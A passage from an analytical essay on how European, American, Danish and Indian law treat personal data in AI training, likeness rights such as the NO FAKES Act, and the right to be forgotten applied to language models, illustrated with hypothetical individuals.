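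Both versions give a right to object to the processing of personal data, but neither alone would settle the disagreement between Hamburg and the EDPB over whether a finished model contains personal data.

### Sensitive data that a developer cannot delete

The Council's text has a separate rule for sensitive data, such as information about health. Web-scale training data contains a lot of it, even when developers don't want it. As Cornelißen explains, the text would allow such data only as an incidental residue, so a developer could not deliberately collect it and would have to delete any it found. If deletion is technically impossible, the developer would have to keep the data out of outputs and away from third parties.

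Suppose the charity run's website mentions that Maron took part after cancer treatment. A developer that finds the page in its dataset can delete it, and technical obstacles rarely prevent this. The fallback of filtering outputs makes most sense for a model that has already learned the fact. The law would then accept a filter instead of deletion for some of the data that the GDPR protects most strictly.

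This rule would give supporters of a right that stops at the output much of what they want, but it does not rest on Hamburg's reasoning. If weights could never hold personal data, the law would have little need for a fallback covering data that a developer cannot remove. The ban on passing the data to third parties could also cause trouble for developers who publish their weights, since everyone who downloads the model would receive any personal data it retains.

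The exact condition may matter a good deal. The European Parliament's summary of the Commission's proposal describes an exception when removal is "disproportionate", while Cornelißen describes the Council's condition as technical impossibility. If the final law adopts the Council's condition, a developer could not choose a filter merely because retraining costs too much.

The Council also kept the existing definition of personal data but added an article on pseudonymised data, in which a code or other substitute replaces a person's name. Such data would not count as personal for a recipient who cannot tell whom it concerns. A developer that bought pseudonymised records for training might then have no duties to the people in them, even at the dataset stage. The data would become personal again if the developer passed it to someone who could identify those people.

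### Germany's vote and Parliament's position

Accounts differ on whether Germany supported the Council's decision. noyb wrote that the text passed with German support, but Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Germany voted against it, together with Austria and Estonia.

Rudl's account is more specific and fits better with the other known facts. Austria had publicly rejected the compromise two weeks earlier as not ambitious enough, in APA-OTS's *Österreich fordert mehr Rechtssicherheit und Innovationskraft im europäischen Datenrecht* (2026). Germany's main complaint was about the protection of trade secrets, which *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) mentions as one of its red lines. Germany had also wanted an impact assessment.

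Stroebele Romero describes Germany as the country pressing hardest for further deregulation, with a proposal to exempt certain companies, non-profits and individuals from the GDPR altogether. Duffy (2026), in *Die Kampagne von Big Tech gegen den Datenschutz in Europa*, also says that Germany and Ireland back the technology companies' campaign. A German vote against the package was therefore not a vote for stronger privacy rights. noyb seems to be right about the direction of German policy but wrong about the vote.

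Other governments objected to the AI article itself. Spain wanted companies to keep justifying any use of real people's data. Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia argued that the GDPR should not contain special rules for one technology.

The European Parliament has no position yet, though one is expected in February. Its two lead negotiators have more than 1,500 amendments to work through and disagree about the basic aim. Marina Kaljurand, a social democrat, says she will accept no compromises on data protection. Aura Salla, of the centre-right European People's Party, wants real deregulation and believes Europe will never have leading technology companies unless it allows them to use data. Talks with the Council can't start until Parliament has a position, and the current GDPR applies until Parliament and the Council agree.

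### Whether the Council's text would make AI training automatically lawful

noyb's main criticism is that Article 88bis would make almost any use of personal data lawful as long as it happened in the context of AI. Companies could draw on decades of chats and social media posts, and on data about people who had never been their customers. Max Schrems, noyb's founder, calls this "digital expropriation". He also expects it to help American companies most, since few European firms have comparable stores of data or the money to exploit them.

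Irish minister Helen McEntee defended the agreement, saying it would simplify the rules while "maintaining high standards for data privacy and citizens' rights" (The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, 2026). Her colleague Thomas Byrne cited lower compliance costs and greater competitiveness, according to White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. Supporters can add that the article would confirm an existing practice, since many developers already rely on legitimate interest.

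The supporters have the stronger argument on the narrow legal point, because Article 88bis does not make training automatically lawful. It refers to the ordinary provision on legitimate interest, which includes a balancing test. Under the EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026) on legitimate interest, final since 10 November, companies should carry out and document the whole assessment before they start.

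But a test can remain in the law and still become easier to pass. The digital-rights network EDRi (2026) warned that regulators and courts could read the Commission's version as a presumption that large-scale reuse of data is legal, and that this could make the right to object ineffective. That criticism applies more strongly to the Council's version, because it drops the Commission's unconditional right to object. A person who has never used Meta or LinkedIn, and whom no developer has told about the training, would have to find out about it, explain why her situation is special and then wait to hear whether the company's reasons outweigh hers.

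## The view that people should control replicas of themselves

Supporters of a likeness right think people should control imitations of their face and voice, but have much less control over what others know about them. They would forbid a realistic video, made without Anders Krol's consent, in which he recommends a diet pill. They would still let a developer train a model on everything the newspapers wrote about him, and let the model answer questions about the hospital contract.

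### Why imitation differs from knowledge

Voters need to know what Krol signed as minister, and a historian may want to write about it. Nobody has a comparable need to speak in his voice. A ban on unauthorised replicas therefore does the public fairly little harm, much less than a ban on knowing about him could do.

A replica also does a different kind of harm. If a chatbot claims that Krol takes diet pills, readers can treat this as a chatbot's claim and check it. In a convincing video, Krol himself seems to make the claim, and people may believe what they think they saw him say over his denial. An obscene image made from Ilse Maron's staff photograph, by contrast, can humiliate her even if everyone who sees it knows that it's fake.

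For performers, the harm is also economic. A company with a clone of a singer's voice can use it for an advertisement instead of hiring her, whereas she loses no work to a model that can list every song she has recorded.

The view also has a practical advantage, because a court can compare a video with a person's face without deciding whether a model's weights contain personal data. The comparison is the same whether the generator was trained on the person's photographs or a user uploaded one.

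Imitation and knowledge overlap inside a model, since a generator that can draw Krol from his name alone has learned what he looks like. Supporters can accept this because they want to regulate what people do with the model, not what it has learned. The drawback is that a likeness right doesn't protect Maron's home address or the story of her café's bankruptcy. It also usually doesn't cover a chatbot that writes in Krol's style, because text doesn't reproduce his face or voice.

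### Who supports a likeness right

Much of the American support comes from the entertainment industry. SAG-AFTRA, the union for screen actors, made digital replicas a central issue in its 2023 strike and backs federal legislation. The Recording Academy (2026), which awards the Grammys, took artists to meet 40 members of Congress. In IPWatchdog's *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage* (2026), Mitch Glazier of the RIAA, the record labels' association, says that 92% of consumers worry about the effects of deepfakes. Consumers who worry about deepfakes don't necessarily support the remedy the labels prefer.

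The bill's lead Senate sponsors, Republican Marsha Blackburn and Democrat Chris Coons, make a broader case. At a hearing on an earlier version, which Tech Policy Press transcribed, senators warned about the abuse of children through deepfakes as well as the threat to artists' livelihoods. Blackburn has since emphasized scammers more. Denmark's government has proposed a similar right for everyone, not only performers.

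### What the NO FAKES Act would prohibit

The U.S. Senate Judiciary Committee replaced the text of the NO FAKES Act before sending the bill to the full Senate. Its version requires a digital replica to be newly created, highly realistic and readily identifiable as a particular individual. Either the person must not have performed or appeared in the recording, or someone must have since materially altered the recording's fundamental character. The bill would not cover a cartoon of Krol, which is not realistic enough, or a real interview with him that had only been colour-corrected, because its fundamental character would be unchanged.

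Every individual, famous or not, holds the right, and so does anyone who acquires it by licence or inheritance. The definition of an individual doesn't require citizenship, so Krol could probably use the right against a video on an American platform.

Making a replica in private would remain legal. People would be liable only if they made a replica available to the public and knew, or deliberately avoided knowing, that it was unauthorised. This leaves a gap in the argument about scammers, because a criminal who clones a man's voice and phones his mother for money has arguably not made anything available to the public. The call may well be a crime under other laws, though.

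A label saying that a video is AI-generated would not be a defence. This rule makes sense for the obscene image of Maron, which harms her with or without a label. The rule is harder to justify for a harmless clip whose label prevents anyone from being fooled.

The bill exempts several uses:

- News, public affairs and sports coverage may use a replica that is the subject of the report or materially relevant to it. A broadcaster could show the diet-pill video to warn its viewers.
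- Documentaries and biographical works may portray a person as themselves, with some fiction, as long as the replica doesn't create the false impression of an authentic recording in which the person took part. A restriction also applies to replicas in songs set to film.
- Commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire and parody are exempt if they are genuine and the use is consistent with the public interest.
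- Fleeting or negligible uses are exempt, and so are relevant replicas in advertisements for any exempt work.

None of these exemptions applies to a replica that depicts sexually explicit conduct, so nobody could defend the image of Maron as satire.

The committee also addressed faces invented by image generators, some of which will look like real people by accident. A publisher would not be liable for a purely coincidental resemblance if the real person has no public recognition or their likeness has no commercial value. Maron would usually lose such a case and a film star might win it, which reflects how much the bill draws on the law of celebrity endorsements.

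### Tools and training

Under the bill, a company can also be liable for offering a product or service that is primarily designed to produce unauthorised replicas of specifically identified individuals, has only limited commercially significant use apart from that, or is promoted by the company for that purpose. This would cover a website that sells access to a "Krol voice" without his permission, but probably not a general-purpose image generator, even if thousands of its users asked for pictures of Krol.

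Under the bill, the maker of such a general tool also isn't liable merely for supplying it to a user who publishes an unauthorised replica. The user is liable for publishing the replica, and a platform that hosts it may be liable if it ignores a valid notice.

The bill does not restrict training on a person's image or voice. The nearest provision gives people the right to authorise the use of their likeness in connection with a product that would otherwise be illegal under the three tests. A company that trained a model on Krol's speeches to sell his voice would therefore need his permission to offer it to the public. But a company that trained the model and never released it would not break this law, because liability comes from offering the product.

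The developer of a general model would not have to search its dataset for Maron or change the model's weights, so the bill would barely limit what models can learn.

### Where the bill stands

The committee voted unanimously on 18 June 2026, despite some disagreement. Cogent Strategies' *Your Face, Your Voice, Your Right* reports that three Republicans, Mike Lee, Ted Cruz and Eric Schmitt, raised free-speech concerns, while the Democrat Alex Padilla drew attention to the obligations on platforms. According to ArcaMax, Blackburn was meanwhile negotiating with the White House over a larger package that would include the NO FAKES Act and override some state rules on AI and child safety.

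That package stalled, and on 30 September Blackburn asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026) reports that Cruz, who had voted for the bill in committee, blocked the request and said the bill wasn't ready. He asked whether it might cover the AI-generated images that President Trump shares, or satire from The Onion. Coons replied that the bill had already been through hearings, technical review and committee amendment, and called it "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is".

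The bill was still not law in December 2026. If Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to introduce it again. If enacted, it would take effect 180 days later and would not cover earlier conduct.

### Denmark's sections 65a and 73a

Denmark's government wants to amend the Copyright Act to give people a right over digital imitations of themselves. A draft that the culture ministry published in July 2025 contained two main provisions. Section 65a would protect performers against realistic digital imitations of their performances. Section 73a would protect everybody against realistic digital imitations of their personal physical characteristics, such as their face and voice. Under both, others would need consent to make an imitation available to the public, and the protection would last until 50 years after the imitated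 person's death.

The draft exempted satire, parody and social criticism, unless they were misinformation that could seriously endanger other people's rights or interests. Like the American bill, it regulated what people share and did not restrict training AI models.

Accounts differ on whether these sections are already law. The 2025 draft gave 31 March 2026 as its starting date, and some descriptions treat that date as settled. But the government was still bringing a bill to parliament in October, according to Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people's faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026). The News International's *Denmark moves to ban AI deepfakes shared without consent* (2026) reported that parliament had not yet approved it. The current culture minister, Zenia Stampe, hoped the law could take effect at the turn of the year, according to B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde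 at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026). Someone had turned a picture of Stampe into a video without her consent.

On 7 December the lawyer Olson (2026), in *Denmark's unique deepfake law*, already referred to a law and a "new deepfake regime". Parliament may have voted by then, or he may have been looking ahead to the new year. Given the minister's timetable, people in Denmark most likely could not yet rely on the new sections in early December 2026, and the March date is almost certainly wrong.

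### Tennessee and India

Tennessee's ELVIS Act, a likeness law written with AI in mind, took effect in July 2024. It added voice to the state's existing protection of names and images, and covers simulated voices as well as real ones. It also allows claims against anyone who distributes a tool whose primary purpose or function is to produce an identifiable person's photograph, voice or likeness without authorisation. This test is close to the first of the three in the NO FAKES Act, and probably wouldn't cover a general-purpose generator either. The federal bill would not override the Tennessee law, because it preserves state claims that existed on 2 January 2025 over digital replicas and tools that can produce them.

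India has no statute on digital replicas, so its courts have relied on privacy, performers' rights and the rules against falsely implying an endorsement. In 2023 the Delhi High Court temporarily barred a group of defendants from exploiting the actor Anil Kapoor's name, image and voice, including with AI. In 2024, in a case brought by the singer Arijit Singh, the Bombay High Court took the preliminary view that it violates a celebrity's rights to offer, without permission, tools that convert any voice into the celebrity's.

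The actors Abhishek Bachchan and Aishwarya Rai Bachchan also objected to training. Reuters reported in October 2025 that their lawsuits challenged a YouTube policy that lets creators allow other companies to train AI models on their videos. The couple argued that models trained on videos misrepresenting them would produce more misrepresentations of them. The Delhi High Court had by then ordered the removal of hundreds of links and barred various uses of the couple's likenesses, but those orders did not decide whether training on such videos was unlawful.

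The Bachchans' argument is the best reason to doubt that a right over imitation can stay separate from a right over training. If a model reproduces a false portrayal because it learned from one, removing each new copy doesn't stop it from producing more. However, the Indian orders are weak support for extending the right, because the courts issued them before a full trial. The claimants were also stars whose names and faces have obvious commercial value, so Maron would find it harder to rely on the orders.

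### Signing the right away

If people can license their likeness, an employer or a record label can press them to sign away control of it. An unknown actor may accept any clause about replicas to get her first film role, and the contract could then let the studio use her face without hiring her again.

The NO FAKES Act limits how control of a person's replica can pass to others. Nobody can transfer the whole right during their lifetime, and the committee added that creditors can't take it in a bankruptcy. A living adult's licence can last at most ten years, must be in writing and must include a reasonably specific description of the intended uses. The committee also removed a provision that would have let a representative sign for a living adult. For someone under 18, a licence needs a court's approval, can last at most five years and ends on their eighteenth birthday.

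These limits have gaps. The actor could sign another ten-year licence when the first expires, and the bill sets no minimum payment. A studio could also keep using a finished film that contains her replica after the licence ends, if it kept to the original terms. The limits on licences don't apply where a collective bargaining agreement governs digital replicas, so her protection there would depend on how well her union had negotiated. A record label with an exclusive contract can sue in its own name over a replica of its artist, which helps an artist who can't afford a lawyer but also gives the label its own interest in her voice.

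Ordinary users face a similar problem, because a social network might try to obtain a licence through its terms of service, and American law generally accepts electronic signatures. A clause that allowed "any use" of a member's face would probably fail the requirement for a specific description, but a longer and more careful clause might satisfy it.

Supporters can reply that a ban on licences would be worse for many of the people it was meant to protect. Voice actors may want to earn money from replicas of their voices while they do other work. Studios and labels already ask for replica rights in contracts, often with no federal limit on how long those rights last. The bill would give performers more protection than they have now.

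The reply doesn't show that the bill gives people enough control over their replicas. Under the GDPR, people can withdraw their consent to the use of their data at any time. A likeness right could work the same way, perhaps with compensation for a company that has already spent money on the replica. Producers would object that nobody will finance a film if its lead actor can withdraw halfway through. That objection is fair for films but much weaker for a social network that wants to put its members' faces in advertisements.

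The right is most clearly commercial after the person dies. It lasts for ten years after the death, and the heirs can then renew it for five years at a time, up to a limit of 70 years, if they show authorised public use of the likeness. The committee made this easier to show by counting any commercially available recording in which the person is readily identifiable. A film star's heirs could therefore renew the right by filing a notice every five years while the films are on sale. Maron's family would normally lose the right after ten years, although an obscene replica might distress them just as much after that.

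### Whether copyright is the right vehicle

Copyright rewards people for creating works, but nobody creates their own face in that sense, and people will have faces with or without an exclusive right. Section 65a fits fairly well into Danish copyright law, which already protects performances, but Section 73a fits badly because it would protect Maron for simply looking and sounding like herself. Even the trade press calls the proposal a personality rights bill, as in World IP Review's *Denmark targets AI deepfakes with landmark personality rights bill*.

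The reply is that platforms act on copyright claims. Olson describes the Danish proposal as a tool for takedowns under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU law on the duties of online platforms. The DSA requires hosting services to provide a way to report illegal content, but largely leaves other laws to define what is illegal. If Danish law forbids sharing an imitation without consent, Maron could report a video as illegal because it imitates her and was shared without her consent. She would not have to show that it defames her or invades her privacy. A platform that clearly knew the video was illegal and left it up would risk losing its protection from liability.

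The NO FAKES Act uses intellectual property in a similar way. Section 230, an American statute, protects websites from most liability for what their users post, but not from intellectual property claims. The bill classifies its new right as intellectual property for this purpose. If it were a privacy right instead, platforms could probably ignore many of the takedown notices.

This explains why legislators chose the label, but a property right also brings licences, heirs and decades of protection after death, none of which Maron needs to have an obscene image taken down. A legislature could instead write a separate personality right and state directly that platforms must act on it. That would be tidier, but it would take longer than amending an existing law and might attract more opposition.

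### The risk to lawful satire

Suppose a comedian posts a realistic video of Krol signing the hospital contract blindfolded, ten days before an election. The American bill's exemption for satire should protect it. But Krol's office can send the platform a notice that identifies the video and says the office believes in good faith that it is unauthorised and not exempt. To keep its protection from liability, the platform must then remove the video as soon as is feasible. If its main business is hosting users' uploads, it must also remove later uploads that match the video's digital fingerprint, a code that identifies that particular video.

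The comedian can send a counter-notice, but this takes more effort. The comedian must sign it by hand in front of a notary, make a statement under penalty of perjury and accept that an American court can hear the case. The platform would pass a copy to Krol's office, with the comedian's contact details. After that it may restore the video, but it doesn't have to, and if it does, it must wait at least 14 days, by which time the election will be over.

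The penalties also give the platform a reason to remove the video. If it leaves the video up and a court later decides that the exemption didn't apply, it could owe $25,000 even if it had tried to follow the rules, or up to $750,000 for a single work if it had made no good-faith effort to. The bill reduces the damages for a platform that reasonably believed the material was not a digital replica. That wouldn't help here, because the comedian's video is plainly a replica and the uncertainty is over whether it counts as satire.

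Blackburn denies that the bill threatens free speech and presents it as a way to stop online scams. The bill's penalty for abusive notices is a better answer to the free speech objection. Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* points out that failing to consider the exemptions in good faith would count as a knowing misrepresentation. Krol's office could then owe $25,000 per notice, or the actual damages plus legal fees if that came to more. This might well deter a politician from reporting every joke about him, but not one who considers the exemption and sincerely decides that it doesn't cover the video.

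The objection is therefore strong against the bill's takedown procedure but weaker against the right itself, leaving aside what the American constitution allows. Congress could keep the right but let the comedian contest a notice without a notary, and let the platform restore the video at once while a court considers the dispute. That process would be too slow for Maron, who needs the obscene image removed within hours. But the bill already separates her case from Krol's by denying every exemption to sexually explicit replicas, and Congress could use the same distinction to decide which replicas a platform must remove before any dispute is heard.

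## The view that individuals should not hold a veto over what models know

Under the likeness bills, a developer could still train a model on every true fact about Anders Krol. Opponents of a personal veto think no other law should let him stop that. They give two reasons, and people who accept one often reject the other.

Press-freedom groups and free-speech lawyers argue that facts about people are part of public discussion, so those people shouldn't be able to withdraw them. Some privacy scholars argue that individual control protects nobody very well, because data about one person also reveals things about others. These scholars want stricter limits on information that don't depend on individual requests, whereas the free-speech lawyers mostly want fewer limits.

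### Freedom of expression in the GDPR

The hospital contract concerns the supplier, the hospital and the taxpayers who paid for the equipment, as well as Krol. If Krol could remove it from every model, he would be deciding what everyone else could learn from them, and he has more reason than anyone to want it gone. European law incorporates much of this argument.

Under Article 17(3)(a) of the GDPR, the right to erasure does not apply to the extent that using the data is necessary for exercising the right of freedom of expression and information. That right belongs to readers as well as publishers, so a company can cite its users' interest in knowing the information. But the use isn't necessary just because the information is true and somebody once published it.

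Article 85 of the GDPR requires each member state to reconcile data protection with freedom of expression in its own law. States must exempt journalism, and academic, artistic and literary expression, from much of the GDPR where necessary. The details vary by country, but the local newspaper can probably keep its report on Ilse Maron's café online. An AI developer would find it harder to claim the journalism exemption for a whole model, because people also use the model for other purposes, such as recipes and tax questions.

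Article 17(3)(a) limits the right to erasure but doesn't mention the right to object. A company that receives an objection under Article 21 has to present the public interest as one of its compelling grounds for continuing. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Key Findings From the Latest 'Right To Be Forgotten' Cases* points out that even a company that uses data lawfully may face such an objection.

### What the courts decided about search engines and archives

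The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) ruled on this conflict in 2014, in *Google Spain SL v Agencia Española de Protección de Datos*. Mario Costeja González wanted Google to stop linking his name to old newspaper announcements of a property auction held to recover his social security debts. The court decided that a search engine may have to remove such links from the results for a person's name, even if the newspaper published the page lawfully and leaves it online. The person does not have to show that the links caused harm.

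The Court of Justice said that, as a rule, a person's rights outweigh both the search engine's economic interest and the public's interest in finding the information by searching for their name. The main exception is for people with a role in public life. The announcements of Costeja González's debts were sensitive and 16 years old, and the court saw no particular reason for the public to need them, though it left the final check to the Spanish court. The Court of Justice also noted that the exemption for journalism might protect the newspaper but did not appear to cover Google.

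Five years later, in *Judgment in Case C-136/17* (2019), which lawyers call *GC and Others*, the CJEU considered four people whose requests Google had refused. They were a politician who wanted to hide a satirical photomontage about her relationship with a mayor, a former spokesman for the Church of Scientology, a man who had been investigated over party funding and then discharged, and a man convicted of sexually assaulting children. The court explained how a search engine should weigh such requests and left the four outcomes to the French courts.

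A search engine may keep a link to a page containing sensitive data, such as political opinions or criminal convictions, only if the link is "strictly necessary" for users' freedom of information. For old criminal proceedings, it must consider how serious the offence was, how the case ended and how much time has passed. It must also consider the person's later conduct and role in public life, the public's current interest and the consequences for the person.

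The CJEU added that even when a link stays, the search engine must arrange the results to reflect the current legal position. A report that a court cleared someone has to come before reports of the original accusation. Opponents of a veto can readily accept this remedy because it helps the person by giving readers more information.

Two managers of an investment group asked Google to delist articles they called false. According to the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-460/20* (2022), freedom of expression carries no weight if more than a minor part of the content is inaccurate. The managers had to show that the inaccuracy was manifest, but only with evidence they could reasonably find, and they didn't have to sue the publisher first. Google did not have to investigate on its own and could refuse if the evidence was unclear. The managers could then go to a regulator or a court.

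The managers also objected to thumbnails of themselves in the image results. The court required these to be weighed separately, based on what a viewer could learn from them without the surrounding articles.

The case is harder when a court orders a change to the article itself. The Belgian newspaper Le Soir named a doctor who caused a fatal road accident in 1994, and in 2008 it put the article in its online archive. The European Court of Human Rights' *Judgment concerning Belgium* (2023) notes that the doctor had served his sentence and obtained rehabilitation, and that anyone could find the article by typing his name into a search engine. The Belgian courts ordered the newspaper to replace his name with an X in the online version. Its publisher, Patrick Hurbain, argued that this violated his freedom of expression.

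Voorhoof (2023), in *European Court of Human Rights (Grand Chamber) : Hurbain v. Belgium*, explains that the court took the integrity of press archives as its guiding principle, so that archives should generally stay authentic and complete. It then weighed seven factors:

- the nature of the information
- the time since the events and since publication
- the information's current interest
- whether the person is well known, and their conduct since the events
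- the harm from its continued availability online
- how easily people can find it in the archive
- the effect of the measure on press freedom

The court upheld the order by 12 votes to 5. It reasoned that the article had no topical, historical or scientific interest, that the doctor was not well known, and that the unrestricted online version had given him a "virtual criminal record". This was the first time the court had accepted a change to an article that a news outlet had lawfully published and archived. The dissenting judges thought delisting would have interfered less with the newspaper's freedom. Media Defence's *Judgment in Hurbain v Belgium* records a similar argument, made in an outside submission to the court, that anonymising a story alters the historical record in a way that delisting does not.

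These factors decide most of the requests Maron and Krol might make. The café bankruptcy is old and has little bearing on Maron's work as a physiotherapist, so her position is close to Costeja González's. The hospital inquiry concerns a minister's use of public money, so Krol would probably lose. The planning objection is less clear. Maron took part in a public decision, and her neighbours had good reason to know who objected, but hardly anyone needs her home address from it years later.

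European courts differ in how they weigh a person's rights against competing ones. The CJEU presumes that the person's rights prevail unless there is a reason to decide otherwise. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court weighed the competing rights equally in a 2019 case about a search result. In a companion case about a magazine's archive, it directly rejected a veto, holding that people have no right to filter publicly accessible information according to their own idea of what is relevant about them.

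### The Milan order on Google's procedure

A Milan court found that Google's overly standardised, automated replies to delisting requests did not adequately comply with Articles 17 and 21 of the GDPR, according to Telecompaper's *Milan court orders Google to overhaul 'right to be forgotten' process*. The ruling, which the press reported in October 2026, came in a collective action brought by members of an association called Algopolio.

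The court gave Google until 15 November to let people attach supporting documents to their requests and to give each person it refuses an understandable reason specific to the case. D'Enrico reports a penalty of €20,000 for each day of delay and stresses that the order deletes no news from the web (*Diritto all’oblio, Google deve cambiare procedura*, 2026). Google announced an appeal and told Sky TG24 that dedicated teams already examine every case carefully and balance privacy against the public's right to information (*Diritto all'oblio, Tribunale Milano accoglie azione contro Google*, 2026).

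The order helps people like Maron by requiring a proper weighing of their case, without giving them a veto. AI developers receive requests under the same two articles, so if other courts follow Milan, a developer could not answer Maron with a template and would have to pay someone to read her documents. Companies might then find an unconditional opt-out more attractive, since granting every request costs less than judging each one, and free-speech advocates have good reason to worry about that.

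### True speech and public records in the United States

American law starts much closer to the free-expression view. In *Smith v. Daily Mail* (1979), the Supreme Court held that a state generally can't punish a newspaper for publishing truthful, lawfully obtained information about a matter of public significance. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the sale and marketing use of records showing which drugs doctors prescribed. The court treated creating and sharing information as speech, which the First Amendment protects.

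In the subtitle of a 2000 article, the law professor Eugene Volokh objected to privacy rights as a "right to stop people from speaking about you". On this reasoning, a law requiring a developer to remove the hospital inquiry from a model would forbid true speech because of its content, and the government would need an exceptionally strong reason for it.

The argument assumes that a model's answers count as somebody's speech, which American courts have not settled. Nobody at an AI company chose the sentence a chatbot wrote about Krol in the way a newspaper editor chooses to print a story about him. In May 2025, early in a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output is speech.

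Free-speech organisations sometimes oppose AI companies. The American Civil Liberties Union sued Clearview AI, which had built a face-recognition database from photographs on public websites. In 2021 an Illinois judge let the case proceed despite Clearview's First Amendment defence.

State privacy laws avoid much of the conflict by exempting public information. The California Consumer Privacy Act does not cover information in government records, or information that a business reasonably believes was lawfully made public by the person or by widely distributed media. It also exempts lawfully obtained, truthful information on a matter of public concern. Virginia's privacy law has a similar exemption for publicly available information.

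An American in Maron's position therefore couldn't use these laws against the newspaper report, and probably not against the planning objection. In the EU, both remain personal data no matter how many people have read them. The American exemption has the advantage that nobody has to judge each request, so a politician can't gain anything by sending a persuasive one. But it also protects the publication of Maron's address, which contributes nothing to public debate.

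Civil-liberties groups have raised free-speech objections even to the NO FAKES Act, which covers only imitation. In *The NO FAKES Act Has Changed – and It's So Much Worse* (2025), the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, argued that an earlier version of the bill would lead platforms to remove lawful speech and would threaten makers of general tools. Three Republican senators had First Amendment reservations about the bill, according to Cogent Strategies, but none of them voted against it in committee.

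A right to remove true facts would be harder to defend than a right against realistic fakes, because the law can treat a fake as a kind of deception, and an accurate answer about the contract Krol signed deceives nobody.

### Why one person's data reveals others

The relational argument comes from scholars who want tighter restrictions on AI companies but think individual requests are a poor way to achieve them. In *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (2021), the law professor Salomé Viljoen argues that privacy law focuses on the relationship between a person and the company that collects their data. But companies collect much of this data to learn about populations, and then apply what they learn to other people who share some feature. In one of her examples, data about one person's tattoo helps the authorities act against someone else with the same tattoo.

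Data that one person shares without harm to themselves may therefore harm someone else who had no say in sharing it. In 2018, for example, California police identified a serial killer known as the Golden State Killer by finding his distant relatives in a genealogy database. He had not put his own DNA there, and opting out would not have removed his relatives' DNA.

Maron faces a milder form of the same problem. If she keeps her data out of a model, the model can still learn what physiotherapists tend to earn from other physiotherapists' data and apply this to her. A friend's blog about the charity run may mention her illness. An ordinary opt-out would not let her withdraw either source, although she could object to the blog's remark about her.

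Viljoen doesn't think every such use is harmful. Records of many patients can help doctors treat others, and each patient who withdraws makes the records slightly less useful for this. She criticises both individual control over data and proposals to pay people for their data, because they treat a decision that affects many people as a private one. She wants democratic institutions to decide which purposes justify collecting data about a population, and on what terms.

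Daniel Solove, another law professor, makes a more practical case in *The Limitations of Privacy Rights* (2023). To use their rights, people have to find out which of many organisations hold their data, understand what each does with it and write to each one separately. Few people have time for this, and even those who do can't judge the risk well, because it depends on how a company will later combine their data with other data. Solove thinks privacy laws can include such rights but shouldn't rely mainly on them, and he prefers duties that companies must meet whether or not anybody complains.

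In *The Great Scrape* (2025), Solove and Woodrow Hartzog apply this to the collection of training data. They argue that mass scraping conflicts with nearly every main principle of privacy law, and that the law should judge it by whether it serves the public interest. Free-speech lawyers would like limits on scraping even less than opt-outs, because a limit could keep out whole archives, while an opt-out removes one person's data.

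A narrower general rule might forbid chatbots from giving out any private person's home address. It would protect Maron before she had heard of the chatbot, as well as neighbours who never make a request. A regulator could test compliance by asking the chatbot for the addresses of a random sample of people. The developer would not need a suppression list, which CNIL also prefers to avoid.

No general rule can anticipate that a former patient is following Maron, or that the café story still drives clients away. Somebody has to tell the developer, and a right to object gives her a way to do it. Solove's argument is therefore a much stronger case against making opt-outs the main protection than against having them at all. Viljoen's argument doesn't make individual requests pointless either. Other people's data may reveal roughly what Maron earns, but a model can't infer her exact address from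 the habits of other physiotherapists.

### Whether a right to object amounts to a veto

Supporters of individual rights reply to the free-speech argument that Article 21 of the GDPR already leaves room for the public's interest in matters like the hospital inquiry, so individuals don't have an absolute veto. Most people who ask Google to remove links are private individuals, so the usual request looks more like Maron's.

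The critics can answer that a company does the weighing, with nobody representing the readers who would have wanted the information, and that the newspaper may never hear of the request. The company risks a fine or a lawsuit if it wrongly refuses a request, but very little if it wrongly grants one. This is a good reason to give publishers a way to contest decisions, but it doesn't show that privacy should never outweigh the public interest. The objection is strongest against an unconditional right, such as the one the Commission first proposed in the Digital Omnibus, because nobody would then weigh the public interest.

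True, public facts can also do harm once somebody gathers them. This was a main reason for the decision in *Google Spain*, where the court observed that searching for a name gives any internet user a "structured overview" of a person's life, made of pieces they could otherwise have connected only with great difficulty, if at all. Maron's clinic, her race results and her address each seem harmless on their own pages, but by combining them the former patient can learn where she works, where she lives and which event she enters every spring.

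The US Supreme Court accepted a similar point in 1989, in *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee*. It let the government withhold a person's compiled criminal record from journalists, even though the separate entries might be public in courthouses around the country. The case concerned what the government must release, so it does not limit what private companies may publish, but it undermines the assumption in state privacy laws that people have no privacy interest in public information.

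Kolpakov goes further in defending erasure. *The AI right to unlearn* describes the deeper function of the right to be forgotten as self-determination, a person's authority to decide when the past stops defining them. This describes Maron's interest in the café story well, but it can't be right for Krol, because his past decisions also matter to the patients and taxpayers they affected.

### Whether the search-engine cases carry over to models

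None of the European cases above concerned a language model. A chatbot could easily cause the same harm as in *Google Spain*, and the harm may be greater, because a search engine gives the reader a list of links to open and compare, whereas a chatbot can write the finished profile. The court also tied Google's duties to its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities", which would let a judge adapt a developer's duties to what the developer can do.

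The remedy carries over to models much less well. When Google delists the café report from searches for Maron's name, the page stays online and can still appear in searches for the café. Because the public loses only one route to the information, it is fairly easy to favour privacy. If a developer removed the bankruptcy from a model's weights, the model might be unable to tell a local historian why the café had closed, even if the question didn't mention Maron. A clumsy removal could also damage what the model knew about other people in the story.

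A developer could therefore argue under Article 17(3)(a) that changing the weights restricts users' freedom of information more than delisting does, and so needs a stronger justification. Maron's lawyer could reply that a model is not an archive. The newspaper and the library would still have the report, so the public would lose less than in the Hurbain case, where the court accepted a change to the newspaper's own online copy. This reply will become less convincing if people start asking chatbots instead of consulting newspapers and libraries.

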